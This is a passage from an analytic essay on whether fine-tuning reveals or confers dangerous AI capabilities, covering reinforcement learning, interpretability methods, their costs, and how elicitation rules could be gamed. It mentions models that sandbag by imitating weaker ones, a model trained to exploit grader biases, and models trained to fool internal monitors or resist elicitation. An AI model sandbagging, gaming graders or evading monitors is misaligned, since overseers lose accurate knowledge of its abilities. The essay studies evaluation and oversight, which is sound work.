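The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan's results. Starting difficulty may explain part of the difference. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it sometimes solved, while in this experiment the version that had never seen a chain had to begin with at least three parts, so it may have had almost no successes to learn from. With the experiment's eight attempts at each problem and a success rate of, for example, one in 10,000, over 99.9% of problems would produce no reward. If this explanation is right, whether reinforcement learning can create the combined skill depends on whether the model sometimes combines the steps by luck.

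Choosing between existing skills seems easier than combining them. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model to solve both kinds of problem by working either forwards or backwards, picking the method at random. Reinforcement learning then taught it to choose the method that suited each problem, and accuracy on long problems rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had learned only to work forwards stayed at about 58%. The researchers saw no new method appear. The improvement came mostly from better choices, though the model also got better at working backwards through long problems.

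Other studies suggest that the result depends on what the model has to combine. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of separate maths skills, and they almost always failed problems that required both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that wrote programs to simulate moving objects solved almost none of some unseen combinations before reinforcement learning and 60% to 70% afterwards. It still failed when the objects moved in qualitatively new ways. The paper's explanation for the different results is that simulation code can be merged piece by piece, whereas the maths problems need a new line of reasoning. The arrangement of the steps can also matter. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned to solve Countdown puzzles with evenly divided subtasks before they learned deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided solutions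 remained unreliable.

Practice at combining skills helps more consistently. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems into longer ones for training. On test problems with three parts, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The paper predicts the same for AI agents, which have to coordinate many calls to software tools as well as make each one correctly.

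The risk of misuse depends partly on whether the attacker can combine the model's skills himself. A user could write a short script that asks Yuan's model for one function at a time and passes each answer to the next step. By the estimate above, the script would succeed on about 73% of three-function problems that the model almost always fails when asked all at once. A skilled attacker who knows the steps of a cyberattack could do the same without any fine-tuning. An amateur doesn't know the steps, so a model that has learned to combine them would be much more useful to him. Evaluators should therefore count the skills a model had before fine-tuning as dangerous when the likely attacker can supply the plan. When he can't, they should ask how much it costs to train the model to produce one.

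When a deployed model acts unprompted, no user supplies the plan, so it isn't enough for the model to have had the parts of the capability before fine-tuning. The evaluators also need to know whether the original model ever combines them. They could give it many attempts at the whole task, with tools and a general instruction to plan ahead. If it never succeeds, but fine-tuning on examples that combine the parts makes it succeed, the evaluators should treat the combination as conferred, even if nearly every component in the circuit existed before fine-tuning.

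### What it means to say that a model can do something

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with conditionals. On a simple version, being able to swim means that you would swim if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds when that output is best explained as directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

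Their test for whether a model is trying compares its outputs under small changes to the input. If the flaw-finding model is trying to find the flaw, its answer should change when the flaw is moved to another line, but not when a variable is merely renamed. The test also identifies accidental successes. A model told to answer "57" to everything will be right about 23 + 34, but it will still answer "57" if the question changes to 24 + 34.

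To measure a capability, evaluators discard outputs that were not attempts, including refusals, and see how often the rest succeed. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse usually changes how often it tries, not how often it succeeds when it tries. It is therefore fairly natural to say that fine-tuning reveals a capability when it makes the model try more often and the model's success rate when trying was already high, and confers one when it raises the success rate of genuine attempts.

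The account also applies to combined skills. In Yuan's study, some of the errors before reinforcement learning came from ignoring the instruction to combine functions, and others came from misunderstanding how the functions fit together. An answer that ignores the instruction is not an attempt at the combination, so it is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. An answer that gets the order of the functions wrong looks like a failed attempt. Training reduced both kinds of error, so by this standard it probably both revealed and conferred capability.

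Behaviour doesn't always show whether a model is trying. A sandbagging model that convincingly imitates a weaker one will change its answers in sensible ways and still get many wrong. Evaluators might need a mechanistic test to distinguish it from a model that really is weaker.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more inclusive view, on which a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active. This view would count an ability that no prompt or affordable training could bring out. It may also be too inclusive, because a large network has so many possible subsets of components that some might do a simple task by accident if researchers could freely choose what to disable.

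The conditional account has difficulty with abilities that nobody can elicit. Suppose safety training worked so well that a model would never try to write hate speech under any conditions. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. As a possible fix, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, which they measure by how likely the model is to produce a suitable output.

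Availability measured in this way is a matter of degree, and so is the difference between fine-tuning and training from scratch. A mechanistic test therefore can't find a sharp boundary, but it can still separate clear cases. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how difficult an ability is to elicit by the computing power needed for fine-tuning, which would give evaluators a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer.

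Someone still has to decide where on the scale to act, and that should depend on how severe the harm is. Harding and Sharadin already accept this for reliability, where they allow that a single success may be enough to cause concern about some harmful abilities. The same reasoning applies to the cost of training. If one success could help start a pandemic, evaluators should count the ability even if it takes $1 million to bring out, though they might ignore an ability to write phishing emails if bringing it out cost as much.

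## Do the interpretability tools work on frontier models, and what would using them cost?

A mechanistic test would help most in judging what a deployed model might do unprompted. This question matters most for the largest and newest models, but most circuit comparisons so far come from small ones. Prakash and colleagues worked with models of seven billion weights, and Chhabra and colleagues used GPT-2-small (about 124 million). Gupta and colleagues included a model with 70 billion, but the behavior they studied, following a user's hint, takes only one token.

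Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and list scalability, incompleteness and benchmarking among its open problems. They also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

### Circuit tracing in a commercial model

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing circuits in a model it was selling. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a circuit made of neurons is hard to read. The researchers therefore trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a second network that reproduces the output of the model's feed-forward blocks from a large dictionary of features. Only about a hundred features are active on any one token, and many correspond to concepts a person can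 name, such as "Texas".

Replacing a model's feed-forward blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts by using only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

To study one prompt exactly, they add the replacement's errors back in and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then

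$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace an answer back to the words of the prompt. The result is an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, and the researchers prune most of them. Removing nine-tenths of the features typically reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

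*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

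Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They judged this themselves, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model, released in October 2024, so it is far from the frontier today.

Explaining a quarter of examples is a good rate for researchers, who can choose which ones to pursue, but an evaluator has to explain the tasks on which fine-tuning produced a worrying improvement. If there are 40 such tasks, the method might explain ten, probably the simplest ones.

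### What the graphs suggest about fine-tuning

Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "harmful requests" that are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. These receive input from many features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mainly in ordinary pretraining text. Lindsey and colleagues infer that fine-tuning built the general concept from specific ones the model had already learned, which makes this another mixed case of revealing and conferring.

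Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of the model that had learned, in an earlier experiment, to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. When they asked it for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the graders' biases contributed to the answer, but a more direct link from cooking to chocolate contributed more. The researchers think training had both strengthened a general mechanism and built a shortcut.

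They found such parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated. A tuned model may therefore use an old mechanism and a new one together, so a mechanistic test has to estimate how much each contributes to the improvement, as in the calculation for Goat-7B.

### Where the method fails

The method doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that a "correct answer" feature on option B led the model to say "B", but not how the model worked out that B was correct. This is a serious gap because many proxy tasks for dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice questions.

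Another example is a malware request disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost everything in that part of the graph is reconstruction error, which the researchers can't interpret. The dictionary was presumably trained on little text of this kind, which people often write when they try to get around safeguards.

The graphs also leave out inactive features unless a researcher adds them by hand. A model might sandbag by suppressing the features it needs for the right answer, and the graph would then omit them. Researchers can look for these features by comparing two similar prompts, only one of which activates them, but they have to know roughly what they are looking for.

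Finally, the replacement model may get the right answer in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test each one by intervening in the original model.

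### From one token to hours of work

Each attribution graph explains one token. The longest plan Lindsey and colleagues traced covers a single line of verse. Before writing the second line of a couplet, the model activates features for words that could end it, such as "rabbit". The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

An AI agent that attacks a computer network for several hours may write hundreds of thousands of tokens, run programs and react to their output. Suppose its success depends on ten decisions, which an evaluator would first have to find. If the method had an independent one-in-four chance of explaining each decision, it would explain all ten in about one run in a million.

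Most of the circuit comparisons in smaller models have the same restriction. The logit difference compares two possible next tokens and has no obvious equivalent for a working cyberattack. The flaw-finding task suits these methods unusually well because the answer is a line number.

Evaluators could reduce the work by focusing on what fine-tuning changed. They could run the original model on the transcript of a successful run by the tuned model and record where the two models' next-token predictions differ sharply. If that happens at only 30 points, evaluators would need 30 graphs or patching experiments. This method would miss a skill that consists of many slight improvements, and nobody seems to have shown that it works on tasks lasting hours.

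### Scores that depend on the method

Even for short tasks, a circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices researchers must make. For example, researchers can disable whole components or single connections, do so at every token or only at some, and replace the disabled activations with zeros, an average or the activations from another prompt. Among seven earlier studies, no two made all the same choices.

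Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2-small circuit that completes sentences with the right name. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. When Miller and colleagues disabled connections instead of components, this score typically rose well above 100%. Other combinations of settings gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the average activations.

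A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. The original study used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

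The scores also vary widely around these averages. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that matches the full model on average may therefore still explain many individual answers poorly.

Even in models whose circuits are known in advance, whether a connection counts as part of the circuit can depend on what its activations are replaced with. Miller and colleagues studied tiny models compiled with Tracr. In one of them, a certain connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's activations with those from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit, but replacing them with zeros destroys the positional information, and by that test it is.

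An earlier benchmark scored three search methods against a circuit defined by replacing activations with zeros, although the methods themselves replaced activations with those from other prompts. None of them scored perfectly. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using the methods' own kind of ablation, and had all three search for connections, each scored perfectly. A method's benchmark score may therefore depend as much on whether the ablations match as on its ability to find circuits.

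An evaluator can reduce the problem by using the same settings before and after fine-tuning. Some of it will remain, because training shifts the model's usual activations, and an average activation that was harmless in the original model may disrupt the tuned one. A sensible evaluator would also repeat the comparison with several reasonable settings and distrust a conclusion that changes with them.

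### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a behaviour has only one circuit, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several calculations give this result, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

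Many different circuits in this network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the researchers could interpret a single circuit in several ways. They also searched the network for particular algorithms, and two incompatible ones each got a perfect score on the usual causal test in several places.

This could mislead an evaluator. Suppose the original flaw-finding model contains two circuits, P and Q, and either one is enough for the task. A search finds P before fine-tuning and Q afterwards. Because P and Q share few components, the evaluator concludes that fine-tuning built a new mechanism, although Q was there from the start.

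Evaluators can take two precautions. They can run the tuned model's circuit in the original model with the original weights, as Prakash and colleagues did with Goat's 175 heads. They can also search the original model for the circuit twice, using different prompts each time. If those two circuits share only 60% of their components, a 60% overlap after fine-tuning is not evidence that the circuit changed.

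Nobody knows how often large models have such duplicates. Llama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form about $10^{308}$ possible sets, so researchers can't check them all. If they find that an old circuit accounts for most of the improvement, that is still evidence of reuse, even if other circuits could also do the task. Failing to find such a circuit is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning conferred the ability, because researchers may have missed it.

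### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Transcoders and crosscoders are extensions of the sparse autoencoder. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done badly in a practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and datasets and tested them on others.

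An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the real activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost relevant information.

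Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although autoencoders had helped them spot accidental patterns in their own data. They based the decision partly on other groups' results. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), for example, used autoencoders for tasks such as finding flaws in datasets, and got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results repeatedly misled them at first, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared each time they worked hard on a competing method.

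Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the harmful-intent test was a poor test of autoencoders, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. He would count a linear probe used only as a detector as an alternative to interpretability, because nobody has to understand what it has found, so its success suggests that interpretability in general is less necessary for the task. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the decision was based on many disappointments, and that useful applications should be easier to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

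Both sides have a point, but Marks's matters more for elicitation. A linear probe doesn't show whether fine-tuning made use of what the probe detects. To find that out, evaluators need a method that gives them some information about how the model works. Autoencoders might still provide this despite doing poorly at detection, though a dictionary that loses relevant information makes a poor basis for it.

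To test whether sparse autoencoders find real features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. An evaluator looking for a dangerous skill is likely to be interested in rare features.

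They then trained autoencoders on two real language models, keeping part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones on the standard tests. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones, on how easily another model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

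The result shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's actual concepts. A finding such as "fine-tuning used 40 old features and 3 new ones" would therefore need support from interventions in the model itself. The result doesn't show that the features in normal autoencoders are random. In one version of the experiment, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could still determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length, which may be enough to pick up a real concept.

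### How developers use internal evidence

Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready their method is for safety audits. They think it very likely that it would miss a computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing should therefore change one's mind only slightly. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and the method would detect one a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

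$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8} \approx 16\%.$$

Developers use internal evidence to detect behaviours, as in Anthropic's model diffing for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models with little compute. Neither use establishes where a dangerous skill came from.

None of the elicitation rules published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google base the verdict on a circuit, and OpenAI used test scores when deciding to release the gpt-oss weights. A developer that disregarded a dangerous score because a circuit looked new after fine-tuning would go well beyond current practice.

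### What the computation costs

Computing is a minor obstacle for the simpler methods. Take the 70-billion-weight model again, with 1,000 pairs of programs, each 1,000 tokens long. Edge attribution needs one forward pass on each program in a pair and, in the version Wang and colleagues used, five gradient steps. At $2N$ FLOP per token for a forward pass and $6N$ for a gradient step, the total for a million tokens is

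$$10^6 \times (2 \times 2N + 5 \times 6N) = 10^6 \times 34 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The 1% budget for this model was $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, about 26,000 times what the calculation would use. The calculation would take about 80 minutes on one H100 chip running at half its top speed, and would cost less than $3 at $2 an hour. Evaluators could repeat it 100 times, for different checkpoints, prompts and ablation settings, using less than half a percent of the budget.

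Checking the estimate by exact patching takes more compute. A typical model of this size has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 5,200 components. Patching them one at a time takes 5,200 forward passes over the million tokens. Patching each connection between two components separately would take about 13.5 million passes.

Attribution graphs need a dictionary, which can be the largest expense. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or about 3,844 hours on an H100. Their description of the design implies a rough formula,

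$$C \approx 6\,F\,d\left(1 + \frac{L}{2}\right)T,$$

with $F$ features, $L$ layers, $d$ activations per layer and $T$ training tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, with 42 layers and 3,584 activations, it gives $7.1 \times 10^{21}$, which is close to the published estimate. The table applies it to a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations. The larger dictionary matches the size of the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose biggest training run used about 16 billion tokens.

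| Computation for the 70-billion-weight model | FLOP | Compared with the 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.004% |
| Exact patching of each component | $7.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.2% |
| Exact patching of each connection | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 30 times as much |
| Transcoder, 5 million features, 3 billion tokens | $3.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 48% |
| Transcoder, 30 million features, 16 billion tokens | $9.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 15 times as much |

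At $2 an hour, the smaller transcoder would cost about $34,000 and the larger one about $1.1 million. A developer can use the same dictionary for every question about a model, so the cost per evaluation may be modest. The formula also leaves out optimisations that Ameisen and colleagues say could make training much cheaper. But nobody knows how many features a frontier model's dictionary would need to reliably include the rare ones.

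Fine-tuning may also make the dictionary out of date. Smith and colleagues found that training an existing autoencoder a little further on conversations worked about as well as training a new one, so full retraining may not be necessary. Autoencoders for a single layer are far cheaper to train, but they show much less of a circuit. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one A100, an older chip.

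### Examples, labour and access

Fitting everything in memory takes some engineering. At 16 bits each, the 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Edge attribution also has to compare the outputs of all 5,200 components at every token. Storing each output at its full width of 8,192 numbers takes 85 gigabytes for a 1,000-token program. Storing the heads' outputs in the smaller form the model first computes reduces this to less than 3 gigabytes, but requires some extra calculation later.

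Preparing the examples is likely to cost far more than running the model on them. Patching requires matched pairs, such as a program with a flaw and a repaired copy. The two should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up, and should differ in almost nothing but the flaw. If a specialist needs half an hour per pair and charges $100 an hour, 1,000 pairs cost $50,000. Some tasks may have no good pairs; for instance, it is hard to say what the "repaired copy" of a plan for a laboratory experiment would be.

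A researcher then has to interpret the attribution graph, which often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections after pruning. Lindsey and colleagues group related features by hand and built special software for reading the graphs, which they say takes time to learn. If each graph took two hours, a researcher would need about a year to interpret 1,000 of them. At the success rate they report, only 250 of those would give a satisfying explanation.

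Automation could reduce this work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a system that groups features by their responses to specially written prompts. In a test on two circuits for naming capitals, the simplified graphs scored 0.83 on completeness, which measures how much of the important features' input the graph accounts for. They scored 0.53 on a stricter measure that counts only paths explained from beginning to end. These examples are short and familiar, so we don't yet know how well the system would work on a dangerous task that nobody has studied.

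All of these methods require access to the model's activations, and most require its weights. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts through an API therefore can't use them without the developer's help. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, free software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models. It only works on models for which someone has already trained transcoders. An institute checking a closed model would need the developer to provide the weights and either a dictionary, such as a set of transcoders, or the computing power to train one.

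Evaluators who do their own fine-tuning already have a copy of the model from before it. If they suspect that the developer's training hid an ability, they also need checkpoints from before that training, as Chhabra and colleagues had for their damaged GPT-2-small. Ten checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model take up only 1.4 terabytes, which is cheap to store. But the developer has to decide during training to keep them, and be willing to share them afterwards.

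## Who could manipulate each kind of criterion, and how would it show?

A developer whose fine-tuned model scores just above a danger threshold may have to delay its release or pay for stronger safeguards. If the rule counts only abilities the original model had, the developer avoids both when a mechanistic test indicates that fine-tuning conferred the ability. If the rule instead limits fine-tuning effort, the developer benefits when the model doesn't reach the threshold within that limit.

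Someone can manipulate a mechanistic test after the model has passed the threshold, by looking for an analysis that explains the success away. They would have to manipulate an effort limit earlier, during the fine-tuning, before anyone knows what score a full effort would have reached.

If a second company fine-tunes the model and the result helps someone commit a crime, the original developer will prefer the finding that fine-tuning conferred the capability, while the second company will prefer the finding that it revealed a capability the model already had. An evaluator paid by the developer shares some of the developer's interest, because the developer may not hire them again. An evaluator whose donors are worried about AI could lean the other way. These interests can affect the findings even if nobody lies, because people tend to recheck results they dislike and accept the ones they expected.

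### One model, opposite verdicts

In an invented example, fine-tuning raises the flaw-finding model's score from 20% to 75%, and the danger threshold is 60%. Under the rule, the ability counts as the original model's if the circuits before and after fine-tuning have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5. However, the rule doesn't specify whether to compare nodes or edges, or how many edges to keep. The analyst ranks each model's edges by score and tries three cutoffs. The numbers in the table are also invented.

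| Edges kept in each circuit | Edges in both | Edge overlap | Nodes in each circuit | Nodes in both | Node overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 40 | 36 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 | 200 | 170 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.18 | 900 | 860 | 0.91 |

An analyst who compares nodes concludes every time that fine-tuning revealed the capability. An analyst who compares edges reaches the same conclusion with 100 edges, but with 1,000 or 10,000 concludes that fine-tuning conferred it. The developer could truthfully report an edge overlap of only 0.18 and release the model, while a critic could truthfully report a node overlap of 0.91.

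Published studies leave the cutoff to the analyst too. Earlier work had reached 85% faithfulness with 1% to 2% of the edges, but Wang and colleagues kept 5% because they wanted faithfulness above 70% on harder tasks and a larger model. Another team could just as reasonably have insisted on 85% and ended up with a different circuit.

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter in practice. The study compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion weights with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model read a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then completed a sentence about the same fact. The base models went along with the false statement 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned models 22% to 37%. The researchers asked whether tuning had "rewired" the circuit or only "gated" it by changing how strongly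 the same heads acted. They had registered in advance that an overlap above 0.6 was high and one below 0.3 was low. Their rule used only nodes to choose between the two verdicts, and they classified all three models as gated.

For Qwen-2.5-3B, the edge overlap was 0.67 among the top 10 edges, 0.39 among the top 50 and 0.35 among the top 1,000. The node overlap was 0.82 for the top 10 heads and 0.54 for the top 20. Pandere and colleagues based their verdict on the average of the overlaps for two lists of ten heads, which was 0.603. One fewer shared head in either list would have put Qwen below the threshold for "high".

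Readers can check all this because the researchers published the results for every cutoff. But people can apply even a registered rule loosely. The researchers call the overlaps at 1,000 edges "low", for example, though these range from 0.35 to 0.47 and the researchers define low as under 0.3.

It is also unclear how much overlap is normal. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that circuits for different tasks often have an edge overlap of 0.05 to 0.15, which makes Qwen's 0.39 look high. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports pairs of circuits for the same task that shared 49% to 67% of their nodes and only 4% to 6% of their edges. A low edge overlap may therefore mean only that the second search found another circuit for the same task.

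Trying many analyses makes a convenient answer likely. Suppose fine-tuning revealed the ability, but any single reasonable analysis has a 15% chance of wrongly giving "conferred". With ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%.$$

Analyses of the same two models are not independent, so the real chance would be lower. But an analyst can also vary the prompts and the ablation method, which Miller and colleagues found can change a circuit's score drastically.

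### A budget spent badly

Teams that spend the same amount on fine-tuning can make very different efforts. In another invented case, two teams each spend $1 million on the flaw-finding model. The first puts the whole sum into one run, using demonstrations from a weak model and an untested learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment), and the model scores 38%. The second spends $150,000 on short runs with 15 combinations of data and settings, then $850,000 on the best one, and the model scores 68%. Both teams accurately report spending $1 million and have the invoices to prove it. With a danger threshold of 60%, only the first team's result lets the developer release the model without further safeguards.

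The first team may simply have been careless, and an auditor who looks only at spending can't tell the two teams apart. A compute cap has the same problem, because extra passes over the same data use up the allowance while teaching the model little. A team can fill a quota of examples with near-duplicates.

The results themselves are more informative, and METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines list several warning signs. Success rates should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest, so failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Another warning sign is that the model is noticeably worse than earlier generations at following instructions or using tools. If the model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the team may have fitted its methods too closely to the development tasks.

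METR also checks which runs the researchers exclude. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the team then excludes 20 runs as faulty, 18 of them successes. The score falls from 60% to 53% (42 of 80). METR lets researchers redo runs spoiled by bugs, but treats a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check the team's explanation for each failure.

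At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR recommends having another team try to do so. If the evaluators expect this, they have a good reason to try easy improvements themselves.

### Safeguards for both kinds of rule

Fixing the choices in advance removes much of the freedom to manipulate the result. For a mechanistic test, the developer would specify the measure, the number of edges, the prompts, the ablation method, the threshold and what happens if the result falls between two verdicts, all before fine-tuning starts. For an effort limit, it would specify where the data come from and how many settings to try. Anyone could then compare the plan with the report. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about safety that others can cleanly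 verify or falsify. An example of such a claim would be that the circuits share fewer than half of their top 1,000 edges.

Committing to a rule in advance doesn't prevent manipulation if the rule itself is biased. A developer could learn from older models that a cutoff of 10,000 edges nearly always gives the verdict "conferred", then register that cutoff years ahead. Testing the rule on planted models whose history the examiner knows but the analyst doesn't would expose this. METR suggests testing an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model.

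The same idea extends to mechanistic tests. An examiner could prepare ten models and toss a coin for each to decide whether fine-tuning will reveal a hidden skill or teach a missing one. An analyst who guessed would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). A method that always answered that fine-tuning taught the skill would be right about half the time. The set of models should resemble real cases, including models with odd but harmless habits, since such models caused false alarms in the UK's auditing game. The examiner must also keep the set secret from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy.

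Independently rerunning a mechanistic test is much cheaper than rerunning the fine-tuning behind an effort limit. By the earlier estimate, edge attribution on a 70-billion-weight model costs less than $3 in computing, so a second analyst with the weights and prompts could try dozens of cutoffs in a few days. Repeating $1 million of fine-tuning costs another $1 million, though a cheaper check is to repeat a few short runs with better data or settings and see whether the score rises quickly.

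Full reporting takes little work under either rule. Developers would publish the overlap at every cutoff they tried, and the data, settings and score for every fine-tuning run, including abandoned ones. An auditor could compare the reported runs with the computing logs, which would normally include any runs the developer left out.

The model itself can also lead honest evaluators to a wrong verdict, even if they follow a good rule. Developers can train a model so that internal monitors give wrong readings, and a model may resist elicitation that relies on training.

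### Who gets to check

Outsiders have usually been unable to verify either kind of result. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from 2024, notes that Google DeepMind did not let outside testers fine-tune the Gemini models it shared with them. Those testers could not have found out whether more elicitation would have raised the scores. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that external evaluators typically can't see a model's activations either. It cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which METR called "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

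Outside evaluators' access improved in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has begun to receive employee-level access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits.

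The last exclusion is a serious obstacle for mechanistic tests. METR could hardly rerun a circuit comparison without knowing the model's heads and layers, unless Anthropic supplied software that let METR run it without seeing those details.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of three levels of access and needs approval to publish, though Anthropic says it will consider expanding these rights after the review. Under the current terms, if a company and SecureBio disagreed about how well the company had elicited a model's biology skills, the company could keep the disagreement private.

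OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in model internals, so it would be the natural one to check a mechanistic test. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to.

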